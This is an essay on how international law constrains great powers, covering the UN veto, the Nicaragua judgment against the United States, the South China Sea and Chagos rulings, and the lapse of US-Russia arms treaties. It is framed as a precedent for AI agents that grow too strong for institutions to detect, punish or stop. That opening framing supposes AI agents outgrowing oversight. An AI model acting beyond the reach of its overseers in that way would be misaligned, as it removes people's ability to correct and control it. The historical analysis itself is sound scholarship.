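# Great powers beyond the reach of international law, and what they suggest about AI agents

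## How international law works without an authority above states

International law is the body of rules that states treat as binding in their dealings with one another, chiefly the treaties they join and the customs they accept as law. No government stands above states to make them obey. Scholars of international relations call this lack of authority anarchy. The term doesn't imply disorder, since letters still cross borders and ambassadors still do their work. The lack of authority matters most with a great power, a state so strong that no court or coalition can coerce it without losses that others normally won't accept. This raises the question of what still restrains an agent that becomes too strong for any court to punish.

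People now ask this about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act in the world with little supervision. They ask because such agents may outgrow an institution, becoming so strong that it can no longer detect, punish or stop a breach. Great powers are the available precedent because they have been in roughly that position for centuries, and historians know a good deal about how they acted.

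### Sovereignty, consent and the Court

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, starts from the "sovereign equality" of its members and keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters. A state can be sovereign in this sense and still be bound by law. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart treated sovereignty as autonomy within the limits set by international rules (Payandeh, 2010, *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*).

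A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but a state cannot simply opt out of international law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, lawyers generally read the UN Charter as giving members no right to leave, and custom binds newly independent states that never had a chance to agree to it. Some prohibitions, such as those on torture and genocide, allow no exceptions. However, a state can often keep its disputes out of court.

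The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. Joining the UN makes a state a party to the Court's Statute but does not count as consent. A state can consent in advance by making a declaration, which covers disputes with any other state that has made one, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. Nicaragua relied on both routes when it sued Germany, since both countries had made declarations and belonged to the Genocide Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number in force to seventy-five, compared with 193 UN members, according to Karsu (2026) in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*. Declarations can also end, as those of Bolivia,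 Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador have, according to the United Nations list.

The International Court of Justice cannot enforce its own judgments. If a state ignores one, Article 94 of the UN Charter allows its opponent to turn to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

### The Charter's rules on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. The defender must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. In practice, the state that claims to be under attack is the first to judge whether an armed attack has occurred.

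Chapter VII sets out the Council's own powers. The Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if those are inadequate it can use force by air, sea or land (Article 42). Members agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25) and to supply troops under special agreements (Article 43). On paper, this is close to a police force, and Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, count the UN "as originally conceived" among the few international bodies that come close to enforcing their own rules by physical force, as a modern state does.

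The UN Security Council authorised UN member states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990–91. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* describes the Security Council as paralysed over the more recent wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

### What does the work of police

For most rules, enforcement falls to the injured state and its allies, which lawyers call self-help. Its simplest form is reciprocity. For example, a government leaves foreign envoys alone partly because other governments could retaliate against its own envoys abroad. Reciprocity depends on each side being able to retaliate in kind, so it works badly for human rights. No state can deter another government from torturing that government's citizens by torturing its own.

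A countermeasure is a regulated form of self-help in which a state responds to another state's breach with an act that would otherwise be unlawful. In a dispute between the United States and France over an aviation treaty, an arbitral tribunal held that France had broken the treaty and that the American response was lawful. Cutting off voluntary aid is not a countermeasure, because no rule requires the aid and a state may stop it at any time. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (International Law Commission, 2001) sets the conditions for countermeasures. The Commission is a UN body that records existing international law and helps develop it, and the UN General Assembly annexed the text to a resolution in December 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must not involve force, and it must be proportionate, target only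 the wrongdoer and be reversible as far as possible. The response need not mirror the breach, because a strict like-for-like rule would benefit a state whose breach was too outrageous for the victim to copy. A state that wrongly believes itself injured acts at its own risk, since its response may itself be a breach.

The Commission also acknowledged that self-help invites abuse, and that inequality between states makes the abuse worse. A great power can impose countermeasures on a small state on a thin pretext, and can easily withstand any that the small state imposes in return.

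Reputation works more diffusely. If a state has a record of breaking its word, others may demand more security in advance or sign agreements with someone else. Hart thought states needed organised sanctions less than individuals do, partly because violence between states is hard to hide. When a breach is visible to all states, any of them can hold it against the offender. But many breaches are less conspicuous than an invasion. Hathaway and Shapiro mention oil that ships discharge at sea, which inspectors have long struggled to trace to its source.

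States can also enforce rules by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting, and they also find it where there were no police, as in medieval Iceland, which left enforcement to private individuals, and the Catholic Church, which excommunicated offenders. Among states, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has no force of its own, so it authorises the injured member to withdraw trade benefits from the offender. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, all parties can be required to restrict trade with a violator, including those it has not harmed in particular.

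Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that shutting out a state that breaks the rules can fail, and the failures mostly involve strong states. The more a member contributes to a regime, the more the others lose by excluding it, so they may prefer to ignore its violations. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 it had not done so. The United States had supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and Antigua, which has almost no military, also relied on it for security.

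Exclusion also does not work against a state that already takes little part in cooperation. Hathaway and Shapiro write of Myanmar under its junta that "it is impossible to further outcast a voluntary outcast." Exclusion needs force behind it when the excluded party can simply take the benefit. A port may forbid an unsafe tanker to sail, but if the crew casts off anyway, someone has to stop the ship. Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011), a reply on a law blog, attributes all of exclusion's power to states' dependence on one another. If that is right, how well exclusion works against a great power depends on how much it still needs from other states.

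Some restraint comes from inside the state. A legislature can refuse to ratify a treaty, to pay for a war or to pass the law that compliance requires. Payandeh observes that domestic judges increasingly have to apply international law, but he worries that those who think it inferior will let national law prevail. Because these institutions are part of the state, they can restrain a great power where foreign ones cannot, but they also depend on the government's willingness to obey its own courts.

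### Austin's doubt and Hart's answer

The English jurist John Austin concluded in 1832 that international law is not law at all. He defined law as commands, backed by threats, from a sovereign whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody. States have no such sovereign above them, so he called international law "law improperly so called", which rests on general opinion and the fear of provoking hostility. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that much domestic law fails the same test, because customs are not commands and legislators pass laws that bind themselves. He also argued that an obligation is more than a prediction of punishment, so it can exist without sanctions. As Lefkowitz (2020) stresses in *H.L.A. Hart*, Hart did deny that international law forms a legal *system*, because he thought it lacked agreed rules for identifying, changing and adjudicating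 its other rules. But his point about strength matters more for great powers. Individuals within a country are roughly equal in strength, so organised sanctions can work against the few who offend, but states are so unequal that even organised sanctions could not guarantee that the strongest would obey.

Even without an authority above them, states mostly comply with international law. The lawyer Louis Henkin estimated that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner have objected that states may just be following their interests, with the law adding little. That objection is serious for a theory of legal obligation, but less damaging to an account of what restrains the strong, because an agreement that serves both sides will hold as long as it keeps serving them.

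### When an agreement enforces itself

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps without an outside enforcer, because either side would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two states have a treaty, and in each round each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets R. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets the worst payoff. If both cheat, because the treaty has broken down and each is punishing the other, each gets P. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. In a single round, a state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, though both would have preferred R.

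Repetition can change the answer. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and from then on cheats for ever (game theorists call this the grim strategy). Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. An impatient government has a low w, and so does one that doubts the relationship will last. Complying for ever is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Cheating now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Compliance is at least as good when

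w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating today. The bottom is how far it falls once the punishment starts.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state will keep the treaty if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If one side grows so strong that the other's punishment barely hurts it, leaving it with 2.9 per round, its threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. The table shows the totals for a fairly patient state, with w = 0.9, as its payoff under punishment rises.

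| Payoff under punishment (P) | Weight needed to comply | Total from complying (w = 0.9) | Total from cheating (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 30 | 23 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 30 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 30 | 32 |

The state in the last two rows differs from the one in the first only in how much punishment would hurt it, not in greed or patience. Once P reaches 3, no amount of patience will keep it in the treaty, because it does at least as well under punishment as under the treaty and also gains from cheating. The weaker side's threshold stays at 0.5, but its willingness to comply is not enough to sustain the agreement.

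The model makes enforcement look easier than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that the victim notices a breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat collects T twice, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Second, it assumes that punishment never ends, whereas a lawful countermeasure has to stop when the offender complies and makes reparation. If the cheat kept its gain and was punished for only two rounds, the threshold would be about 0.62. With only one round of punishment, it would be 1, which is unattainable.

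Clearing the threshold does not guarantee good behaviour either. Two states that each expect the other to cheat will both keep cheating, however patient they are. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* adds that repetition by itself achieves surprisingly little. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in it, which removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first.

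The game also has only two players. Two powers may keep a bargain that harms a weaker people or state with no say in it. Even lawful countermeasures can harm third parties, and the International Law Commission accepted that companies might go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement. So an account of any great power and any rule should cover what the rule was, who could enforce it, what the power did, what (if anything) restrained it, and who was harmed.

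## The Security Council veto and Nicaragua's judgment against the United States

The UN Charter gives the Security Council something like police powers but exempts five states from them. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any substantive decision, including one aimed at themselves. In 1986 the United States used its veto to protect itself from a judgment of the International Court of Justice, which Nicaragua had won after the CIA mined its harbours. The United States never complied with the judgment. Congress, which controlled the funding, did far more than the Court to limit the American war against Nicaragua, though it wasn't acting to obey the Court.

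### How the exemption got into the Charter

The American, British and Soviet leaders settled the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* (Pérez Gil, 2026) quotes the State Department's records of the talks. Stalin was prepared to protect the rights of small states, but would never accept that they could judge the acts of a great power. He also argued with Churchill about the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. Churchill replied that the new proposals would make such an expulsion impossible. His foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, thought the voting rule unreasonable and expected the British public to dislike it. Churchill disagreed, citing what he called the realities of the international situation.

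The "Yalta formula" became Article 27(3) of the Charter. Procedural decisions now need nine votes out of fifteen, and all others need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice an abstention does not block a decision, so a permanent member has to vote against a decision to veto it. Pérez Gil adds that deciding whether a matter is procedural counts as a substantive decision, so a permanent member can veto that too.

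The formula's one concession is that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI. The party may still vote on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. On paper, then, the Council can criticise a permanent member's conduct in its own dispute, but the member can veto any attempt to coerce it.

Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, and some argued that it violated the principle of sovereign equality. The conference's sponsors (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) answered that, in the world as it then was, the five permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act on decisions they had not agreed to. They also had practical reasons, since enforcement might use their own armed forces. The League had also let every member of its council block action, and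 had faltered without the United States, which never joined. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, the American senator Tom Connally told the objectors that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

The veto is nearly impossible to repeal because any permanent member can block the change. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. When the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, the permanent members kept their veto.

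### Eighty years of vetoes

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments from 1946 to the end of 2025. Two were cast in private votes on choosing a Secretary-General, and the official record doesn't show which countries cast them, so the countries' totals add up to 318. The figures on membership below come from Sievers and Daws's *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*. The figures since 1990 come from SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), minus two vetoes cast in early 2026.

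| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 155 | 51 | 41 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 18 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Counts differ between sources. The Council on Foreign Relations gives Russia 162 and the United States 95 as of August 2026.

The Soviet lead dates largely from the early years, when Moscow repeatedly blocked membership applications from countries it expected to side with the West. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has since cast more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) shows that both American vetoes of 2025 defeated drafts that all fourteen other members supported. France and the United Kingdom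 last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama.

Vetoes became much more frequent from 2015. From 1990 to 2014 the permanent members cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts, or about 1.4 a year. From 2015 to 2024 they cast 47 on 37 drafts, or 4.7 a year, and 14 of those drafts concerned the Syrian civil war. Sievers and Daws think some members have become less willing to hide the Council's divisions, which may explain part of the rise. The counts exclude the "pocket veto", in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote. Security Council Report says such threats helped prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

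Vetoes blocked at least three more drafts in 2026. *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (РАПСИ, 2026), from a Russian legal news agency, mentions Russian and Chinese action against a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. This is apparently the joint veto that SCProcedure had added to its tally by 7 April. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 17 September the two countries blocked an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran, although eleven members supported it. The sanctions stayed in force, but the veto removed the experts who checked whether anyone was breaking them.

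In the third veto, on 30 October, Russia blocked an American draft that endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have closed the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. Russia wanted to extend the mission for a year, but its own draft won only three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions. The mandate therefore ran out the next day, according to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026). The mission had spent 35 years on a ceasefire and a promised referendum for the Sahrawi people, who have no vote in the Council. A veto only blocks a decision, so the result may not be what the vetoing power wants.

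### Nicaragua goes to court

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in 1979. The Reagan administration armed and financed their opponents, the contras, and early in 1984 the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua complained first to the Security Council. The United States vetoed the resulting draft on 4 April 1984, according to *Security Council*, the list of vetoes kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, and Nicaragua sued five days later.

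The United States expected the case, and on 6 April it announced that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But the declaration, made in 1946, promised six months' notice before termination. In November 1984 the Court ruled that the United States was bound by that promise, and found a second basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. That October it gave notice that it was ending its declaration, and it has not made another. Among the permanent members, only the United Kingdom still has one.

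The case went on without the United States. When a party is absent, the Court's Statute requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law, so Nicaragua did not win by default. A reservation in the American declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction kept the Court from applying the UN Charter directly. The Court instead applied customary international law, which it found to contain much the same ban on force.

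The Court ruled on 27 June 1986, by twelve votes to three on most of the main points. It held that the United States had used force unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbours and attacking its ports and oil installations, and had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua's affairs by training, arming and financing the contras. It also held that the US trade embargo broke the 1956 treaty.

The United States argued that it was protecting El Salvador, where Nicaragua had been supplying rebels with arms. The judges answered that supplying arms to rebels is not an "armed attack", which self-defence requires. They also noted that El Salvador had not asked for help at the relevant time and that the United States had not reported its actions to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires.

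The Court refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control over the operations in which they were committed. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, argued in a long dissent that Nicaragua had misled the Court about shipping arms. Even so, the majority told the United States to stop its unlawful acts and pay reparation, and left the amount for a later stage.

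### The attempt to enforce the judgment

Article 94 of the Charter obliges members to comply with the Court's decisions. If one does not, the other party to the case can appeal to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures but has no duty to act.

Nicaragua twice sought a Security Council resolution calling on the United States to comply with the judgment. The Council voted on 31 July 1986 and again on 28 October, after Nicaragua had expressly invoked Article 94. Both times, eleven members voted in favour, France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed the draft. Neither draft proposed sanctions or force. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, but this was of little help because Article 94 is in Chapter XIV.

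On 3 November the General Assembly called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. The United States, El Salvador and Israel voted against. No member can veto an Assembly resolution, but the Assembly cannot order compliance.

The war had killed roughly 30,000 people, by the usual estimate, when Violeta Chamorro defeated the Sandinistas in the election of February 1990. Her government wanted American aid and better relations, and in September 1991 it ended the dispute by dropping the case before the Court had set the compensation. The United States paid nothing under the judgment. In repeated-game terms, Nicaragua could threaten almost no punishment, so compliance depended on what the United States already wanted.

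### What Congress could do that the Court could not

Congress began restricting the war before Nicaragua sued. In December 1982 the Boland amendment forbade the CIA and the Defense Department to spend money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration continued the war, saying that its purpose was only to interrupt arms shipments to El Salvador. Congress then capped the spending at $24 million. On 10 April 1984, the day after Nicaragua filed its case, the Senate voted 84 to 12 to oppose using American money to mine the harbours. That October Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence from funding the contras' military operations.

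Members of the president's National Security Council staff instead raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and diverted profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme became public in November 1986 and led to congressional hearings and criminal prosecutions. The ban had not stopped the war, but it had led officials to run the operation in secret and at risk of prosecution.

None of this enforced the judgment. On 25 June 1986, two days before the Court ruled, the House of Representatives approved $100 million for the contras by 221 votes to 209, most of it for military aid. Congress completed the law that October, knowing how the Court had ruled. The House refused further military aid only in February 1988, by eight votes, after the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan had weakened political support for it.

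American courts did not enforce the ruling either. A group that included Americans living in Nicaragua sued to stop the funding, arguing that it violated the Court's ruling. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1988, explaining that under American law a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty obligation.

The administration needed money from Congress every year, and its officials could face trial for evading the conditions attached to it. It needed nothing comparable from the International Court. Congress therefore did restrain the administration, but that restraint depended on a shifting majority, and Nicaraguans had no vote in choosing it. For sixteen months from October 1986, Congress funded conduct the Court had already declared unlawful.

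### China and Britain after losing

China ignored an arbitration ruling that it could not veto. Both China and the Philippines had joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one member take another to arbitration over many kinds of dispute. The Philippines brought a case in 2013, and China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators held unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources throughout the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights to fish and minerals off the Philippine coast, but they did not decide who owned the islands.

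The award is final and binding under the convention, but the convention has no body to enforce it, and Article 94 covers only judgments of the International Court of Justice. China called the award null and void. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines twelve days before the award, sought Chinese trade and investment, so for several years even the Philippines hardly pressed China to comply.

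Later the Philippines revived its claim, and China kept up the pressure at sea. In August 2025 two Chinese vessels collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal, a reef where the arbitrators had found that China unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen out. The next month China declared a nature reserve there. China has not accepted the award in the ten years since it was made. By the end of 2025 it had not built an artificial island at Scarborough, but this is more likely because of American warnings and the US-Philippine defence treaty than because of the award.

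Britain went further towards compliance, although the Court's ruling against it was not binding. In 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, Britain separated the Chagos Islands from the colony. It then removed the inhabitants to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius could not sue, because Britain's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. The General Assembly instead asked the Court for an advisory opinion, which does not require the consent of the states concerned. In February 2019 the judges concluded, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

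Britain replied that the opinion was only advisory, and let the General Assembly's six-month deadline pass. But other institutions began to act on the opinion. A maritime tribunal treated the islands as Mauritian in 2021, and the UN's postal agency stopped recognising the territory's stamps. Britain and Mauritius opened negotiations in 2022. In a treaty of May 2025, Britain agreed to hand over sovereignty and lease Diego Garcia back for at least 99 years. The treaty could not take effect until it was ratified, and in January 2026 President Trump publicly attacked it, though his administration had earlier welcomed it. Britain still administered the islands seven years after the opinion.

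Legal force is thus a poor guide to these outcomes, since Britain moved furthest towards compliance even though its ruling was the only non-binding one. Britain could comply unusually easily, by giving up a title that fewer and fewer institutions recognised while keeping the base, whereas China would have had to abandon claims it regards as vital. The Chagossians gained less from the agreement. They were not a party to the negotiations, and the treaty allows Mauritius to resettle the other islands but not Diego Garcia, where many of them had lived.

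### Does the veto keep the peace?

Defenders of the veto usually argue that it keeps the great powers inside the UN and stops the Council from starting a war against one of them. The League of Nations had neither safeguard. The United States never joined it, Germany, Italy and Japan left, and its members expelled the Soviet Union. No permanent member has left the UN. Pérez Gil credits the Council and the veto with preventing a catastrophic war for eighty-one years. In October 2026, Anna Evstigneeva, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, made a similar argument, reported by РАПСИ, that without the veto the powers' disputes would move from the Council chamber to the battlefield. She also blamed governments that propose resolutions they know will fail to accuse whoever blocks them.

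The Korean War offers some support. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, and China's seat belonged to the government in Taiwan rather than the Communists in Beijing. With neither Moscow nor Beijing there to cast a veto, the Council recommended military help for South Korea. By the end of the year an American-led force under the UN flag was fighting Chinese troops.

That is only one case, and nuclear weapons could explain much of the later peace. Pérez Gil himself says that they prevent wars between great powers, which makes it hard to tell how much the veto adds. The defence also covers far fewer vetoes than the powers have cast. It makes sense when the Council is considering sanctions or force against a nuclear-armed state, but it doesn't explain why the United States had to block a call to obey a court, or why the Soviet Union had to keep Japan out of the UN.

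Critics mainly object that the veto protects states that break the law as well as protecting peace. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres said that states which violate international law themselves sit on the Council and paralyse it. PTI's *Global powers that themselves violate international law sit in Security Council* (2026) reports that he also said other governments copy these states because they expect the same impunity. Russia could veto draft resolutions on its own invasion of Ukraine, and the Council did not act on the American use of force in 2026.

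Some lawyers argue that a veto is unlawful when it blocks action against genocide or other atrocities, though others doubt this. World leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations at a summit in 2005. According to Security Council Report, the summit text contained no call for restraint in using the veto, reportedly because of pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

### Ways round the veto

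The oldest workaround is the "Uniting for Peace" resolution of November 1950. When a veto stops the Council from acting, the General Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force. Any nine Council members can refer a matter to the Assembly, because the referral is a procedural vote and the veto doesn't apply. By the end of 2025 the Council had made eight such referrals, and the Assembly had used the procedure on its own initiative five times. But the Assembly can only recommend, and it has recommended force under this procedure once, over Korea.

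The effect of a General Assembly recommendation depends on whether other states can and will put pressure on the states it addresses, as two crises in the autumn of 1956 showed. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the fighting in Egypt, which they were about to invade. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed one on its own intervention in Hungary. Both matters went to the Assembly, which called on the invaders to withdraw. Britain and France left Egypt before Christmas, largely because the United States refused to help Britain defend the pound until it agreed to go. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary, since no country had similar leverage over the Soviet Union and none would fight a nuclear power over it.

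The Assembly has done better at tasks that need no cooperation from the power in question. In 2016, for example, it set up a body to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria, despite Russia's repeated vetoes of resolutions on the war.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the rule, which had little effect on them. France and the United Kingdom had not cast a veto for decades, and an emergency session was already open on Israel and the Palestinians, the subject of many American vetoes. The rule doesn't require a permanent member to explain its veto, but every member that cast one through 2025 chose to speak.

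Moutawakil (2026), in *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe*, counts fifteen uses of the procedure and says it aims to make vetoes more politically damaging until states use them less. There is little sign of that so far. By September 2025, vetoes had stopped seventeen draft resolutions and three amendments since the procedure began, though nobody knows how many vetoes there would have been without it. At the October 2026 debate on the Iran veto, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

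Voluntary pledges to limit the veto have attracted mainly the permanent members with the least to give up. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but France was the only permanent member to do so. A related code of conduct had 130 supporters, including only two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom.

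Drafters have found a way around the veto at least once, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal lifted UN sanctions on terms that would restore them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism to restore the sanctions in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. But the permanent members had to agree to the arrangement in advance, and Iran is not one of them.

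Article 27(3) contains only one limit on self-interested voting, the duty to abstain. States observed it at first, with eight recorded abstentions between 1946 and 1951, three of them by the United Kingdom. One scholar found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina still followed the rule in 1960, when the Council considered Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, but such abstentions have since become very rare.

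The legal scholar Akira Kato, cited by Security Council Report, argues that the duty to abstain has never lapsed, because states continue to invoke it. But the duty doesn't cover sanctions or the use of force, the Charter doesn't define a "party to a dispute", and draft resolutions seldom state that they fall under Chapter VI. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice to settle some of these questions, but the permanent members are unlikely to help. When Russia voted in 2014 on a draft about its planned referendum in Crimea, none of the other four raised the duty to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that they may have feared losing their own votes in disputes to which they were parties.

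## The end of the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia

Russia and the United States can punish each other, whereas Nicaragua had no way to punish the United States for ignoring a judgment. The nuclear treaties between Russia and the United States are therefore a better test of whether rivals can hold each other to a rule. No court could have enforced these treaties, and each side could veto any attempt by the Security Council to do so. If one side cheated or left, the only penalty was whatever the other side chose to do. Even so, at least one treaty was always in force from 1972 until 5 February 2026, when the last one expired.

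### Leaving without breaking the law

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the New START treaty of 2010 had almost identical withdrawal clauses. Each party could decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and could leave if they had. It had to tell the other side what those events were six months before leaving the ABM or INF treaty, or three months before leaving New START.

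Leaving on these terms is legal, because a state may withdraw from a treaty in any way the treaty allows. The United States gave the full six months' notice when it left the ABM Treaty, so Russia could not complain of a breach. It had failed to give full notice with the International Court in 1984. A withdrawal clause can't keep a determined state in a treaty, but it gives the rival some warning. Six months is long enough to plan a response or start talks, though far too short to develop a new missile.

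### The ABM and INF treaties

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Each side could protect two sites, later cut to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles. This deliberately left both countries exposed to nuclear attack, because nuclear deterrence depends on each being able to destroy the other even after being hit first, so that neither gains by attacking. An effective shield would undermine deterrence, and the side without one would probably build more missiles to get through it.

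President George W. Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, so on 13 December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It left six months later. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him for acting without Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

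Russia's immediate response was modest. The day after the American withdrawal, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. The bigger response came sixteen years later, in 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. One was the Sarmat missile, which was supposed to enter service that year. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Sarmat had its first known successful flight test in four years. The prospect of retaliation long after leaving office is unlikely to deter a president.

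The INF Treaty ended after the United States and Russia accused each other of violating it. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The Trump administration also objected that the treaty left China free to build such weapons, and it gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty ended that August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

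The American government had no good way to punish the alleged breach. Its strongest penalty was to end the treaty, which left Russia free to deploy the missile openly. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 there. The ban had mainly protected people in Europe, and most of their governments had no formal say in ending it.

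### What New START limited and what each side could see

New START took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 Putin and Joe Biden extended it for five more, the only extension it allowed. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. It did not limit warheads in storage or "tactical" weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield.

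Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, and both had promised not to interfere with this monitoring. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, so the two governments exchanged detailed figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors could also visit up to eighteen times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. A joint commission had to meet at least twice a year to deal with disputes, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

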